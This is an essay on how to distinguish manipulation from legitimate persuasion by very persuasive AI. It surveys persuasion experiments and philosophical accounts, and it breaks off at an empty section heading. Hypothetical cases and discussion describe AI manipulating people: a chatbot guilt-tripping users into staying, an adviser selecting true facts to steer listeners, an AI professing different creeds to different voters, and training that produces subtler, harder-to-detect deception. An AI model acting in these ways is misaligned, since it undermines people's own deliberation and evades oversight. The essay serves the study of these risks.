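# Manipulation and legitimate persuasion: which line could protect human deliberation from very persuasive AI

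## What a guarantee of free deliberation would promise

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it consists in, but the disagreement does little harm in daily life, because people recognise the crude cases, forgive the mild ones and argue about the rest. Very capable AI makes the question more pressing. If people talk every day with systems that change minds more reliably than any human, their society may want a rule about how those systems can influence them, and that rule would need a way to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion that someone can apply in practice.

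Some people who study the long-run future of AI want a rule that protects deliberation, meaning people's own thinking and discussion about what to believe, value and do. This guarantee would be a binding promise that neither people nor AI systems will steer deliberation by manipulation. It could be a treaty, a statute or a constraint that developers build into their products. It would still allow influence, since listening to others is a large part of deliberating, and it would not ensure that people reach good conclusions.

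### Why deliberation might need protecting

The guarantee is meant to prevent lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. In the past, the effects of bad persuasion have tended to wear off as followers lost interest, a generation died, or a rival doctrine attracted support. But the owner of a very capable AI could instruct it to uphold a constitution or pursue a set of values indefinitely, and the instruction would remain in force after the mood behind it had passed. If skilled pressure created that mood, there may be no later chance to correct the result.

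*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was the familiar example of a language model, describes how this could happen without any AI disobeying its owner. Ideologies that press their followers to spread them already tend to grow, but their growth is limited because ideas pass imperfectly from one person to the next and because truth has some bearing on which ideas win. Highly persuasive AI would weaken both limits. Groups would then have good reason to keep their members, and especially their children, away from everyone else's content, for fear that a rival's AI would persuade them. At the extreme, the essay foresees communities that can no longer reason with one another, or stable authoritarian rule. Its forecasts are now out of date. It describes its own probabilities as made up and rates the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the size of the more standard scenarios in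 which AI systems pursue goals of their own, but the mechanism does not depend on those numbers.

### Letting machines compete while people think

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed separating deliberation from competition. He uses "competition" to mean making money, racing to build infrastructure, running campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. Competition rewards people for becoming good at winning, for handing decisions to whichever AI is available first, and for adopting whatever ideology spreads best. Pausing competition until people have worked out what they want would require halting both the fighting and any economic development that might give somebody an advantage later. Christiano thinks such a pause is too uncertain to rely on.

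So Christiano suggests delegating the competition to AI. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. Each has an AI earn money, guard property and, if necessary, wage war. The AI systems build up influence for their owners and protect them from the conflict, while Alice and Bob think, talk and settle their differences over ten years or more, perhaps a generation (Christiano later conceded that so long a period may be unrealistic). At the end, each tells the AI what to do with whatever it has gained. If this protection works, events in the competition have little effect on the conclusions they reach.

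The shield does not stop persuasion. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but every conversation also gives them a chance to compete. Bob can filter what he tells Alice, mislead her or play on her fears. He will do this better if he becomes cleverer than she is, so each of them has a motive to hurry and to rely on AI sooner than either would like. An AI that faithfully carries out Alice's intentions is only as safe as those intentions, which Bob can try to change without breaking into anything.

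Christiano accepts the objection and is not sure a clean answer exists. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, but then neither learns from the other, and after a long separation neither can be sure that the other has come back in good faith. They could also agree early on to renounce certain kinds of manipulation, which is an early form of the guarantee. Wei Dai, a writer on the philosophy of AI, replied that in a sane civilisation a great many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and how to make and enforce agreements against it, but he could see almost nobody doing so. Christiano agreed that the problem was surprisingly neglected.

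Wei Dai guessed that bad deliberation could destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that we could lose about a tenth to mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, mostly because someone locks in a poor view too soon, and another tenth to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Neither guess was based on data, but even Christiano's lower one would justify far more work than the subject was getting.

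One objection to protecting deliberation at all, which both of them take seriously, is that competition disciplines thought, because a community that reasons badly about the physical world loses ground to one that reasons well. Wei Dai wonders whether people have ever known how to deliberate properly without that pressure, given that the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest or by the wish to avoid it. This objection counts against shielding deliberation from competition altogether, but much less against banning manipulation, since people could still learn from open argument, rival examples and visible failure.

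Christiano was also inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, so that a person who had been talked into something could not immediately make it permanent. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, gives a worked-out list of such restrictions. It starts from the premise that some good agreements have to be made early. Suppose two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, and each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets (formally, its utility is the logarithm of its holdings). The gamble is then worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to split the total and take 5,000 each. But they have to agree before the outcome is known, because a side that knows it will win has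 no reason to sign.

Early agreements, however, bind people who have not yet had time to reflect. Forethought suggests letting only those parties sign who can show that they really understand the deal, providing ways to void a deal that one side seriously misjudged given what could be known at the time, and capping the stakes, for instance at a tenth of a person's eventual claim on future resources. Forethought acknowledges that there is no agreed way to set the bar for understanding or to choose the adjudicator. These safeguards are for deals over resources and apply only partly to deliberation. A cap limits the damage whatever caused the mistake. A test of understanding does less, because a person may understand an agreement perfectly and want to sign it only because somebody very skillfully chose what she would hear beforehand.

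### Between reasons and threats

Persuasion in the broad sense is changing someone's beliefs, wishes or choices by communicating with them, without force or threats. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons and evidence the person can assess, as when a doctor shows a patient the scan and explains the odds of an operation. Coercion gets someone to act by force, or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Manipulation falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but so do flattery, charm, nagging, background music, appeals to guilt and invented deadlines, some of which are manipulative and some of which are ordinary social life. Defining manipulation as whatever is neither rational persuasion nor coercion therefore locates it roughly but doesn't distinguish it from acceptable influence. Placing it between the two is also a little misleading, because a speaker who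 gives only true reasons but selects them dishonestly looks from the outside exactly like a rational persuader.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls the distinction "contentious" in practice, since researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Its working definition takes a side by treating manipulation as hidden influence. On rival accounts, the fault lies in bypassing reason, exploiting weaknesses, failing to follow the truth, or leading people where they would not go if they reflected.

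It helps to separate what manipulation is from when it is wrong. A woman who flatters a gunman into putting down his weapon has manipulated him, and hardly anyone would blame her. Someone who defines manipulation as wrong has to say that she did not manipulate him, and must find another way to describe what she did. The choice of definition affects how a guarantee should be worded. A rule could allow a parent to praise a child into good habits either because praise is not manipulation or because it is manipulation with a good excuse. The first approach needs a narrow definition and few exceptions, while the second needs a broad definition and a list of permitted purposes. A persuader who wants to get round the second kind of rule will claim to have one of those purposes.

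### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far of AI against skilled humans. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and the researchers registered their main analyses before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. The persuader was either a human or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about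 eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade participants in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for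 a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. An elite debater wrote 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 almost at once and made some 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). This last finding is the most awkward for anyone drafting a guarantee, because it suggests that people cannot be relied on to report being misled.

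These models are not yet superhuman persuaders in the full sense, meaning AI systems that change minds more reliably than the best human persuaders across subjects and audiences. The people they outperformed were strangers to the participants, and the comparison was limited to text, ten policy questions and one charity. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and they note that a friend or a family doctor may have an influence on people that no stranger has.

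Evidence on fading and exposure suggests that AI persuasion matters less than it seems. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment with the same lead author, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Together, these figures suggest that the effects fade gradually.

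*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that laboratory studies leave out the hard part of politics, which is getting people to listen. Its two survey experiments, with 10,417 people, compared chatbots with videos of human advocates, first a three-minute testimonial and then real campaign advertisements of a minute or less. The chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos. The paper estimates that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by conventional campaigning, but that campaigns can expand conventional methods far more easily. The experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the result on persuasive power probably no longer holds. The point about attention holds up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found little systematic evidence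 that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, and it adds that people in real life hear competing views and face greater consequences for being wrong.

This is good evidence against the fear that a single chat will lastingly change a nation's opinions, but weaker evidence against the fears that motivate the guarantee, for two reasons. First, a decision that locks something in needs people's agreement only on the day. A 13-point shift that shrank to 2 points by the following year would still have carried a close referendum. A change in behaviour could do the same without changing opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised signatures on real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, and that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Second, persuasion can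 be repeated. As *Risks from AI persuasion* observed, a persuader does not have to convince anyone permanently if the person trusts it and comes back before the effect wears off. Someone who consults the same assistant every morning is in that position, and no experiment has yet followed such a person for years.

### Four requirements

A test of manipulation that could support the guarantee must identify manipulation by a superhuman persuader, including manipulation that the victim would never notice or complain about. It must also allow ordinary practices. People argue, teach, preach, advertise and console one another in many ways, and a rule that forbade most of them would damage the deliberation it was meant to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against AI manipulation are also likely to curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

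An outsider must be able to check the test. An inspector may have transcripts, training records and perhaps the system itself, but cannot count on the persuader to confess or the person persuaded to report reliably. The test must also still hold when the persuader adapts to it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, so a system can learn to avoid showing whatever signs of manipulation can be measured. A similar problem can arise in honesty training, where, according to the same report, rewarding models for truthful output can inadvertently produce subtler deceptions that are harder to detect.

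Each requirement is easy to meet by giving up another. A limit on message length and speed would be simple to check and hard to evade, and evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests it would be enough to cancel the AI's lead over expert humans. But it would slow an honest tutor as much as a fraud. It would also permit any amount of manipulation at the pace of a champion debater, at all hours and to millions of people at once.

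Limits on persuasion also never affect everyone equally. They most hurt those who have money for advertising or a message that sounds good when shouted, and Christiano expects such people to use their advantage while they still can. A vague test would give them many points to dispute.

### Six cases

Six examples are enough to separate the rival accounts of manipulation.

1. A friend argues openly and soundly that you should change your mind.
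2. A teacher trains small children to be honest by praise and repetition, long before they could follow an argument for honesty.
3. An advertisement for a soft drink offers music and attractive people and no information about the drink.
4. A companion chatbot tells its user, as he is about to log off, that it will be lonely without him.
5. An AI adviser says only true things, and selects them so that the listener will reach the conclusion its owner wants.
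6. An AI tutor, far abler than its pupil, openly corrects his errors and nearly always convinces him.

An acceptable test should allow cases 1 to 3. Case 1 is what the guarantee exists to protect. Case 2 involves no reasons, but without some such training no adults would be fit to deliberate. Case 3 is harder to admire, but most societies tolerate it, and a test that ruled it out would also rule out a good deal of art, courtship and religion. Anyone who wants advertising banned can still ask for a separate law.

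A guarantee of free deliberation would probably target cases 4 and 5. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, some of whom have become strongly dependent on them, and the sentence in case 4 makes it harder to leave. A rule against lying would not stop the adviser in case 5. That case also has the most money behind it, now that many companies are placing sponsored content in AI conversations or putting AI sales agents on their websites.

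Case 6 is the hard one. The tutor hides nothing, plays on no weakness and gives reasons, and the pupil ends up knowing more. Yet the pupil could not have resisted if the tutor had been mistaken or had served somebody else's purposes, and he cannot tell from the inside which kind of tutor he has. Experiments with existing systems give mixed evidence on how much openness helps. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations with people who believed in conspiracy theories. It found that the effect depended on the AI being free to use facts and counterarguments, and that telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) looked at policy issues and found that a notice of persuasive intent cut the average shift from about 13 points to 6.3, while a notice that the speaker was an AI made no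 difference. People may be more guarded about politics than about facts, which would leave the pupil, who has come to learn facts, with very little guard. If a test rules out the tutor because it almost always wins, it also rules out good teaching by anyone much abler than the class. If the test instead allows the tutor because its reasons are open and true, its defenders must explain how people less able than the tutor can establish that the reasons are true and that nothing important is missing.

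## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against what he describes as the dominant view among philosophers, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the victim's rational capacities. These capacities let a person check her beliefs by the rules of logic, weigh her options against what she values, adjust both when she learns something new, and act on the result.

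This view would suit a guarantee of free deliberation, because deliberating largely consists of using the rational capacities that manipulation is said to bypass. An inspector could also examine how an influence works without judging whether it led to the right conclusion. The guarantee would then depend on what counts as bypassing reason.

### Influence with no input from deliberation

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour to which deliberation contributes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the usual examples as hypnosis, behavioural conditioning and subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint for anyone to notice. The entry adds that their power is almost certainly much exaggerated. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid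 attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Philosophers also use a purer, fictional case in which a man called Black uses equipment to control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses.

The philosopher Eric Cave extended the idea to unconscious motives. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives she is not aware of. He uses the term "motive manipulation" for influencing her through those unconscious motives. Suppose you have grudgingly agreed to see a play with a friend who has an unconscious compulsion to check the stove. Halfway to the theatre you trigger the compulsion, your friend turns back, and you both miss the play. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

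In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave gives a stricter definition. His example is a pickup artist who asks a waitress questions that revive old feelings of attraction, ties those feelings to certain gestures and touches, and then uses the gestures to attach the feelings to himself. The pickup artist does not try to make her believe anything. Cave counts this as bypassing her rationality because the method prevents her from changing her motives in response to beliefs that would, if true, give her reasons to change them.

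A liar tries to make someone believe something that, if true, would often give them a reason. So lying does not bypass reason in this sense, and neither does talking someone into giving a real consideration far more weight than it deserves. Cave accepts both results because he wants to explain what is wrong with one kind of seduction without condemning much harmless behaviour. But they are disastrous for a guarantee meant to protect deliberation, since a rule that let a persuader lie freely would protect very little of it.

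Guilt trips and nagging also don't count as manipulation if manipulation must bypass reason. A parent whose teenager has asked for a new phone every day for a month knows what the teenager is doing, and may decide after some thought to buy the phone for the sake of peace. The Stanford entry opens with ten tactics that a man might use on a woman who will not do as he wants, including charm, nagging, guilt and threats to withdraw his friendship. None of them completely bypasses her deliberation, so on the literal reading none of them is manipulation. Requiring only that the influence escape her notice would turn this into an account of hidden influence, and would still exclude nagging, which is done openly.

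### Influence that feeds the wrong things into deliberation

On a looser reading, the victim does deliberate, and the fault lies in what the manipulator adds to her deliberation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If any non-rational influence counts as perverting a decision, then guilt trips and nagging are manipulation after all, and manipulation becomes a true opposite of rational persuasion.

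But much acceptable influence is also non-rational, and it would be odd to call it manipulation. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may give a smoker no new information, and is there to make him feel the danger. Someone who invokes the Golden Rule asks a listener to imagine being on the receiving end of what he is about to do, and this often works more by feeling than by fact. A candidate who buys a suit for an interview hopes to impress the panel, even though the suit is almost no evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day.

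One reply is to use "manipulation" neutrally, so that the candidate in her suit manipulates the panel but does nothing wrong. A guarantee would then still need another way to separate wrongful manipulation from the rest.

A more promising reply is to widen the notion of reason to include apt emotions. Fear of a real danger is an appropriate response to it, and a person who felt no fear might be reasoning worse than a frightened one. On this view, the photograph of the lung is a kind of rational persuasion. But someone now has to decide which emotions are apt. Gorin imagines officials who spread alarm through a compliant press before introducing a security bill that will tighten their grip on power. They differ from the health ministry because they leave their audience more frightened than the facts warrant, but a judge can establish that only by deciding how frightened people ought to be.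 We therefore can't use the definition to identify manipulative emotional appeals without already knowing which ones they are. In politics, citizens are also supposed to work out for themselves how frightened to be, so a regulator who decided this for them would be doing part of the deliberating that the guarantee protects.

### Framing an operation

Nudges show the same difficulty, though nobody lies, threatens or gets upset. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that somebody deliberately builds into a decision to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level, and a surgeon nudges a patient by saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Both descriptions state the same fact, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear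 the survival rate.

The surgeon has not manipulated the patient on the literal reading, since the patient listens, thinks and decides, but she has on the looser reading, because her wording influenced the patient without being a reason for the decision.

Defenders of nudges answer that she had no neutral alternative, because she had to give the figure one way or the other, and even if she gave both, one had to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. The fact that he couldn't avoid bumping into people hardly excuses what he did to his rival.

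The reply refutes the general claim that whatever is unavoidable by accident is permissible on purpose, but it does not show that the surgeon did anything wrong. The man on the train could have stood still in the crowd, whereas the surgeon cannot speak without choosing her words. She can give both figures, though, and a hospital could vary which comes first. A machine could easily follow such a rule for a single statistic. It is much harder to see how the rule would apply to a conversation of several hundred sentences, each with its own order and emphasis and no obvious counterpart.

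Gorin's versions of the case raise a further problem for any rule based only on psychological mechanisms. In the first, a doctor has privately decided not to give a costly treatment to a 90-year-old patient who wants every available treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that one patient in ten does not survive it, and she turns down what he was never going to offer. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated her. In the second, a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that her own settled judgement supports. Gorin calls this manipulation too, but sees nothing wrong with it. Both doctors use the same mechanism, so such a rule would have to treat them alike. Philosophers who write about nudges have tried to sort them by mechanism, but have reached no consensus on which mechanisms are manipulative.

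### The six cases

| Case | Deliberation plays no part | Non-rational factors enter deliberation | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friend's open argument | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Teacher's praise and repetition | Forbidden, unless small children are exempt | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 3. Soft-drink advertisement | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 4. "Lonely" companion chatbot | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
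| 5. Adviser who selects true facts | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 6. Far abler tutor | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |

The teacher is a problem for the literal reading because praise and repetition are conditioning, one of its standard examples. Cave's list of suspect practices includes bringing up children, but only those old enough to reason for themselves. Presumably nobody can bypass a capacity that has not yet developed. But the same exemption would leave the youngest children unprotected from a talking toy that used praise and repetition for its maker's purposes.

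The soft-drink advertisement pairs a product with pleasant feelings and gives the viewer nothing to believe. This is close to what the pickup artist did to the waitress, yet Cave regards much advertising as innocuous. The waitress could see the gestures, so it does not seem enough for a defender to say that the viewer sees the advertisement and is free to discount it.

The chatbot's remark that it would be lonely passes the literal test because it gives the user an apparent reason to stay. If the chatbot really would be lonely, that would be worth considering. The looser reading forbids the remark because it appeals to guilt. If appropriate guilt counts as part of reason, the verdict depends on whether the chatbot can be lonely, which no inspector could determine from a transcript.

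Neither reading counts the adviser as manipulative, because everything it tells the listener is true and relevant, and the listener reasons from it in the ordinary way. The same goes for the tutor, even if it were teaching the pupil whatever suited somebody else.

### A persuader that can work through reason

A superhuman persuader would have little need to bypass people's reason. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was more persuasive than expert humans, apparently because it made so many claims, and the one in *Just the Facts* relied on facts and counterarguments. These results don't prove that the participants reasoned well, but they suggest that a persuasive AI gets much of its power from material that people take in by thinking about it.

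A manipulator can succeed even when the audience reasons competently. Gorin describes a presidential candidate who is sceptical about the existence of God but quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. The plan depends on the voters' rational capacities, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him. A human candidate has to settle on one creed and risks exposure if anyone compares his speeches, but an AI that talks to each voter separately could profess a different creed to each.

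Defenders of the account can say that the candidate subverts his voters' reason even though he does not bypass it. They then need to explain what it means for reason to work properly, and the obvious answer is that it follows the truth or good reasons. That is a different account, and Gorin argues that it also fails, since a manipulator will use good reasons and sound arguments whenever they work.

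If a developer penalised a system in training for using anything that looked like an emotional appeal or a loaded phrase, the system could adapt by selecting and ordering facts, like the adviser in case 5, and keep most of its influence. Human speakers would find the same rule much harder to adapt to. Preachers, campaigners and parents rely on warmth, indignation and example, and few of them could produce checkable claims as fast as an AI does. A broad ban on non-rational influence could therefore widen the AI's advantage over the people subject to it.

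### A ban on particular channels

The literal reading can still support a narrower rule. A guarantee could list and forbid the channels in which deliberation plays no part, rather than asking whether an influence bypassed someone's reason. Subliminal stimuli and direct brain stimulation are the obvious candidates, with an exception for medical treatment the patient has agreed to. Such a ban would permit all six cases. It would also be easy to check, because anyone can find a hidden image by going through the video frame by frame, and brain stimulation requires a device that an inspector can examine.

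Subliminal advertising is a precedent. In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed to have raised sales at a cinema by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the screen for a thirtieth of a second every five seconds. Within a few years, Cave notes, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had banned subliminal advertising, and the European Union's AI Act now restricts subliminal techniques. Researchers tried and failed to replicate Vicary's result, and after five years, according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he confessed that the experiment was "a gimmick". The fear persisted after his confession, and *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* cites a finding that 62% of American adults believe subliminal messages are continually assaulting them.

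Later experiments found effects that were small or hard to reproduce. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, combined 23 results from nine articles and found an average correlation of 0.0585 between exposure and choice, which means exposure would account for about a third of 1% of the variation in what people chose. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, reported that flashing the name Lipton Ice made people more likely to pick that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, found hints of this in an experiment with 230 people, but no effect in a second with 146 people whom the researchers had made as thirsty as they could. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, twice failed to reproduce a related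 finding, that people's estimates shift towards a number they were shown earlier but did not consciously see.

The most favourable evidence for subliminal influence comes from research on priming, in which researchers show people a word or image connected with some idea and then observe their behaviour. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 such studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, with no significant difference between visible and invisible primes. This gives only limited support for subliminal influence, because 84% of the effects came from visible primes, and the few preregistered studies, in which researchers fix their plans before collecting data, showed no effect on average. The overall average fell to 0.03 under one harsh assumption about unpublished failures, although Dai and colleagues think that assumption doesn't suit their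 data and regard the effect as real.

Psychologists in the same field famously reported that reading words about old age made people walk more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts 15 tests of the effect by 2012, with results so varied that the next study could have found anything from a large effect to none. Independent preregistered studies since then have largely failed to find it. Participants could see the words, so these failures are only indirect evidence about subliminal messages, but they are a reason to distrust the older positive results. On present evidence, a subliminal message might occasionally tip a thirsty person towards one brand of iced tea, but that is very far from changing her values.

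The ban would therefore prevent little harm today, but it would also have almost no downside. A system that could watch each viewer and adjust its stimuli might influence people more effectively than a brand name flashed at a whole audience, and a device acting directly on the brain would not depend on perception. Such techniques are easier to forbid before businesses rely on them.

The ban would need careful wording. At a congressional hearing in the 1980s, which Trappey quotes, a broadcasting official pointed out that people differ greatly in what they can perceive, so no single threshold of awareness fits everyone. A rule that set a minimum time on screen would avoid this problem, because inspectors can measure duration without testing viewers. But a chatbot's messages stay on screen as long as the user wants to read them, so the ban would not cover the kind of conversation in which Hackenburg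 and colleagues measured the AI's lead over human experts.

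## Manipulation as hidden influence

The adviser in case 5 does not impair its listener's reasoning. But a listener who found out what it had been doing would feel cheated, because he had mistaken a sales pitch for advice. Some philosophers therefore think the fault lies in concealment rather than in damage to reasoning.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend an influential version of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They write that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Lying is a special case, as when someone pretends that his mother is about to visit to get his partner to clean the house. Putting fruit at eye level in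 a cafeteria is plausibly manipulation too, though perhaps justified, but a nutrition label is not manipulation.

The reasoning behind the definition is well suited to guaranteeing free deliberation. People are always under some influence, but they don't usually feel manipulated by it, because they can notice it and allow for it. For example, a customer can take a shop assistant's commission into account only if she knows about it.

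In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware held that one person manipulates another only if the second does not know, or does not understand, how the first is affecting his choices. One of his examples was withholding information. The business ethicist Alan Strudler later described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. Under Strudler's definition, an influence counts as manipulation only if awareness would have stopped it from working, which an experimenter can test by telling some people about the influence and not others. Ware's wording may also cover influences that would have had the same effect if the person had noticed them.

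*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes the political theorist Robert Goodin's test for manipulation. Goodin counts interference as manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the person's "putative will", meaning the choice she would have made without it. A white lie that changes nobody's decision therefore doesn't count. The second condition is harder to apply to someone who is still working out what she values, because an inspector would have to know how she would have deliberated without the deceiver. Experimenters can estimate this for a group by comparing it with a control group, but nobody can do so for one person who has talked to the same assistant every day for a year.

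### Three things a persuader can hide

A persuader can hide that he is influencing someone, how the influence works, or what it is for. A subliminal message hides all three. A customer may know that a salesman is trying to influence her without realising that he praised her taste because flattered customers spend more. Othello knows that Iago's remarks about his wife are affecting him, but not that Iago wants to ruin him.

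Some writers think manipulation depends on hiding the purpose of the influence. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield defines manipulation as an attempt to change what someone wants or does by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. These views are attractive in practice because a persuader can state a purpose in one sentence, while a full explanation of how a conversation influences someone might run to many pages.

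Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say which facts about an influence must be in the open. If a government prints photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Defenders of the hidden-influence account answer that people can rely on assumptions that are usually correct. A smoker who sees the photograph assumes, more or less correctly, that health officials want to inform and frighten him. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to print it, hoping that smokers would turn to alcohol, his assumption would be false and he would have good reason to feel manipulated.

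This answer gives persuaders a workable standard. They should disclose whatever would overturn the assumptions their audience reasonably makes. A soft-drink advertisement doesn't have to state that it is meant to sell soft drinks, because people already assume so. But people formed their assumptions about advertisers, doctors and priests over a long time. They have had much less time to form assumptions about a chatbot, which may act as a tutor, a friend and a sales agent in the same afternoon.

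### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that much manipulation is not hidden. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. In an example from Gorin, a man wants a promotion that might go to a recovering alcoholic, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. She relapses and he gets the job. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

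Hidden purposes don't explain such cases any better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager whose friends press him to smoke knows that they want him to smoke. Noggle gives a political example, the "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Viewers could easily tell that its makers wanted them to vote against Barry Goldwater, yet people often cite it as a prime example of manipulation.

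Susser and his co-authors suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that has failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but a child who nags for ice cream never tried to hide anything. Defenders also argue that if someone knows she is being tempted and cannot resist, the tempter has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has merely acted on a bad reason. The first half of this reply stretches the idea of coercion, since offering an alcoholic a drink involves neither force nor a threat. The second half would seriously weaken a guarantee, because it would let an AI keep supplying bad reasons as long as it did so openly. Whitfield falls back on "plausible deniability", but Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible.

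Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the target's alertness or luck. If a buyer notices that a car salesman is playing on his pride, then on this account the salesman did not manipulate him. A buyer who could have noticed seems partly to blame. Klenk expects that governments would take the easier course of educating the public and leave the manipulators alone.

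This objection is easier to answer. Klenk reads Susser and colleagues as requiring that the concealment succeed, and they reserve "manipulated" for people who remained unaware. But they also call attempted covertness central to manipulation. Laws against fraud can punish an attempt that fooled nobody, and a guarantee could do the same, so the salesman would be in breach even if his customer saw through him. The guarantee would still not cover the father or the man who wants the promotion. Klenk drops concealment from the definition and proposes instead that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to the target.

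So the account covers only part of what people call manipulation. It could still be the right basis for a guarantee if disclosure protected people from hidden manipulation, and if the rest either did little damage to deliberation or was covered by another rule.

### The Zurich experiment

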